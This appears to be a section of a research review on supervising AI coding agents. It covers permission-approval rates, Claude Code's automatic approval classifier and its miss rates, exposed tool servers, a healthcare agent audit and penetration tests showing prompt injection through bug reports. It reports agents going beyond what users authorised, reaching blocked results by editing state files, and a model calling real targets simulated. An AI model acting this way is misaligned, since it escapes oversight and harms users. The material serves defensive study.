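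In Anthropic's simulated recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had. When they did take them, they had first stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the results don't show what they would do in a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison for a similar reason. They still advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously, because the original incident showed that a model may also call its targets simulated when they are real people.

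## Measurements of permissions and supervision in use

Companies and researchers have begun to measure how people set up and supervise agents in ordinary work, which tests that provoke dangerous behaviour can't show. They count the requests people approve, the permissions people grant in advance and the credentials that tool servers require. Most of the data on approvals comes from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude Code and also sells an automated alternative to manual approval.

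### What an approval rate measures

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. In August it reported a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many users click without reading. This may well be right, but an approval rate can't establish it. If users don't want 3 of every 100 requests, a user who reads them all and rejects those three approves 97%, the same rate as a user who rejects three at random and approves nearly all the unwanted ones.

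Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which takes different judgement from spotting a dangerous command.

The approval rate also leaves out requests that the user never saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can do nearly anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Users who are tired of prompts can turn them off, and their later requests are then not counted in the approval rate.

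To measure whether people pay attention to permission prompts, researchers need to know which requests should be refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

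The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Even if developers at work were three times as attentive, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

### Fewer prompts and looser supervision

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Cursor's *Agent sandboxing* reports that sandboxed agents in its code editor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. OpenAI says that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often when a reviewing agent handles requests to leave the sandbox.

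All three figures measure convenience. Removing a permission prompt is safe only if the sandbox contains the command's effects. Fewer prompts might also help people concentrate on those that remain, which would fit the decline Anthropic saw over long sessions. But Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

OpenAI's internal data gives an idea of how often agents need something outside the sandbox. In March 2026, its reviewing agent approved 99.1% of requests to leave, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead, according to OpenAI. If both figures describe the same traffic and the reviewer made all the refusals, the share of actions that needed review was about

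0.07% ÷ 0.9% ≈ 8%.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next.

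Resilient Cyber sees this as a deliberate change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The per-turn figures can't settle this, because an agent that runs without approvals may take many more actions per turn, so the interruption rate per action could have fallen while the rate per turn rose. Interrupting also works only if there is time to react, and at PocketOS a single request deleted the database.

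### The automatic approval classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier model that decides whether each action may run. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, but not edits inside the project folder or file reads. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might influence its decision, or the pages the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.

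The classifier has a fast first stage that is biased towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first flagged. On its own, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. With both stages, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of overeager ones.

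The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, but the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

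How many of the classifier's alarms are false depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 10,000 actions, 10 are then overeager, and the classifier catches about 8 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, which is about 40. Of its 48 alarms, 83% are therefore false. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, all of them invented because Anthropic gives no real one:

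| Overeager actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 98% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 83% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 32% |

In the first two rows, most alarms would be false, and a person who received every one would probably start dismissing them. Claude Code instead returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to continue. It asks the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. If nobody is there to ask, as with an unattended triage agent, it ends the process.

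False alarms also make it hard to tell from the number of refusals whether a classifier is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a refusal, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

### Why the miss rates differ

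Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Their results are far worse than Anthropic's:

| Test of auto mode | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions (Anthropic) | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out (Anthropic) | 5.7% |
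| The commands shown to 1,053 paid testers (Anthropic) | 11% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions that changed something (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |
| Ambiguous tasks, only actions the classifier reviewed (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to their different tasks and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Obviously destructive commands are easy to recognise, but with a vague request to tidy up, the classifier has to infer what the user meant. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed in their test, so it wasn't simply lenient. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since the test in April, so the current version might do better.

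The classifier never evaluated 36.8% of the actions, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing the file that recorded the system's state. An approval system that checks only shell commands therefore misses these edits, just as an egress proxy misses traffic from a tool server it doesn't cover.

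Anthropic also compared real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is closer to everyday use than any of the tests in the table, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common serious harm is overall.

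### Permissions in published configurations

Researchers outside the companies can't see users' private settings, so they scan what people publish. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 agent setups in public GitHub repositories. Of all setups, 2.5% had settings that gave broad permission to run commands, as did 12.6% of those with the relevant kind of file. Another 3.8% contained a skill, a reusable set of instructions for an agent, that approved broad use of tools in advance.

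These percentages are much lower than Anthropic's figures for its own users, most likely because developers keep their broadest rules in personal settings that they don't publish. A scan of public repositories is therefore a poor way to estimate what agents are allowed to do on people's own computers.

The most common problem was declaring a tool server without fixing its package version, which 24.5% of the setups that declared tool servers did at least once. The program can then change without anyone editing the configuration, so the version that runs may be one the developer never reviewed.

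Kapner and colleagues withdrew 62 findings after discovering an error in their scanner. It had treated one kind of rule as permission to run anything, but Claude Code's documentation excludes the dangerous use of that rule. A second program written to check the scanner made the same mistake. A scan can find the rules a file declares, but their effect depends on how each product interprets them.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports explicit permissions in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5%), compared with 33% of 24,436 files that define automated jobs on GitHub. The agent figure is indicative, according to the paper. Many of the agent files hold instructions for the model, and a project may set its permissions elsewhere, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

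Most public information about finished products comes from their documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed 30 prominent agents and found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for 9, and of a way to pause or stop the agent for 20. The others may have these protections, but a firm choosing a product can't rely on protections that the vendor doesn't document.

### Credentials at tool servers

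Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, located 7,973 working tool servers on the public internet and checked how each one controlled access:

| Access control | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

A tool server may hold its own credentials for the service behind it. If it doesn't check who is calling, anyone who finds it can use it as a confused deputy to reach that service. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled seemed to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which its owner had meant to be private, gave access to more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names and addresses.

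Using OAuth didn't guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one. The sample included only servers that let a new program register automatically and that the researchers could test from start to finish, so the result may not apply to others. Still, it suggests that firms shouldn't treat OAuth support as proof that a server checks tokens properly.

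*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of the 414 servers it audited (91.8%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger study. The two samples differ, and neither covers servers inside company networks. The share of fixed tokens is only a rough guide to the number of long-lived keys, because it doesn't reflect how long each token stays valid or how much it permits.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 published tools and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that act on something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads don't show whether an agent ever called a tool, but the trend suggests that read-only access is enough for a shrinking share of what people want agents to do.

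### Nine agents at a healthcare company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in use at a healthcare technology company, each on its own virtual machine. An audit on 11 March 2026 found 12 API keys in one agent's shell startup file, including a GitHub token and credentials for the company's model provider. That agent and a second one also had configuration files that any account on the machine could read. A third agent's startup file contained a model provider key. The auditor, itself an AI agent with access to all nine machines, fixed these four serious problems the same day. Less serious problems, mostly credentials scattered across project folders, remained unfixed.

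The company had already added a firewall, stricter file permissions, logs of outgoing connections and filtering of domain lookups. Its planned design adds gVisor sandboxes, a credential broker beside each agent, an egress allowlist for each agent and labels that mark outside text as untrusted. Maiti describes this design as deployed in the abstract but later calls it the "current migration target".

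Maiti reports limited results from after the changes. A check confirmed that the four serious problems were gone, and six of the nine machines had no problems above low severity. Maiti doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after. The claim that the full design addresses nine of eleven known attack patterns comes from matching each pattern to a control on paper. The account also refers to a 90-day deployment, although its dated events span only 36 days.

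The repairs were worthwhile, but an agent can still read the credential files under its own account until the planned broker takes over the keys.

### Penetration tests of two products

Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* on two proprietary products that their team at IBM Research tried to break into in 2025. The first, which closely resembles the triage agent, reads bug reports on GitHub, finds the relevant code and proposes a fix. The second lets customers build agents and runs the agents' code on the provider's servers.

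In the first product, someone who could only file a report was able to influence the proposed fix and run unauthorised commands on the server. The server's container could also reach stored copies of other customers' repositories. In the second, the container held sensitive internal data and had no limits on outgoing connections. Some files also persisted between sessions.

The first product's team assumed that a user who tagged a report for the agent was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but a report can contain text that the agent reads and the user doesn't see. The team also relied on lists of permitted and forbidden command patterns, although some permitted commands could start others. Developers also relied on existing cloud monitoring, which didn't raise an alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

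Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in February 2026 and found that its main session still ran outside a sandbox by default. Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and the team had access to the source code of the first product it reviewed. But the findings show that formal review at a company doesn't reliably catch such weaknesses. The team recommends sandboxing all code that an agent runs, making access depend on the task and the data, checking the agent's inputs and outputs, and recording its internal steps and system activity.

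### Where practice departs from the designs

Several published designs depend on a person reading requests carefully. Prudentia assumed this in its tests and Progent assumed it for its best result, but Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

Credential designs rely on each agent having a narrow, temporary permission that services check. But many tool servers accept a fixed token or require no credential, and the healthcare company's agents had working keys in their startup files. Sandboxes also protect only the people who use them, and none of these measurements includes the share of Claude Code users who turn its sandbox on. That share may matter more to everyday safety than the strength of the sandbox.

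Field data can show which settings and habits are common, but not whether a particular setting prevented harm, because people who choose stricter settings may also be more careful or do riskier work. Google avoided this problem when measuring the overhead of Site Isolation: it compared equal groups of Chrome users with and without the feature. An agent vendor could do the same by turning the sandbox on for a random half of new accounts and counting destructive actions in each group.
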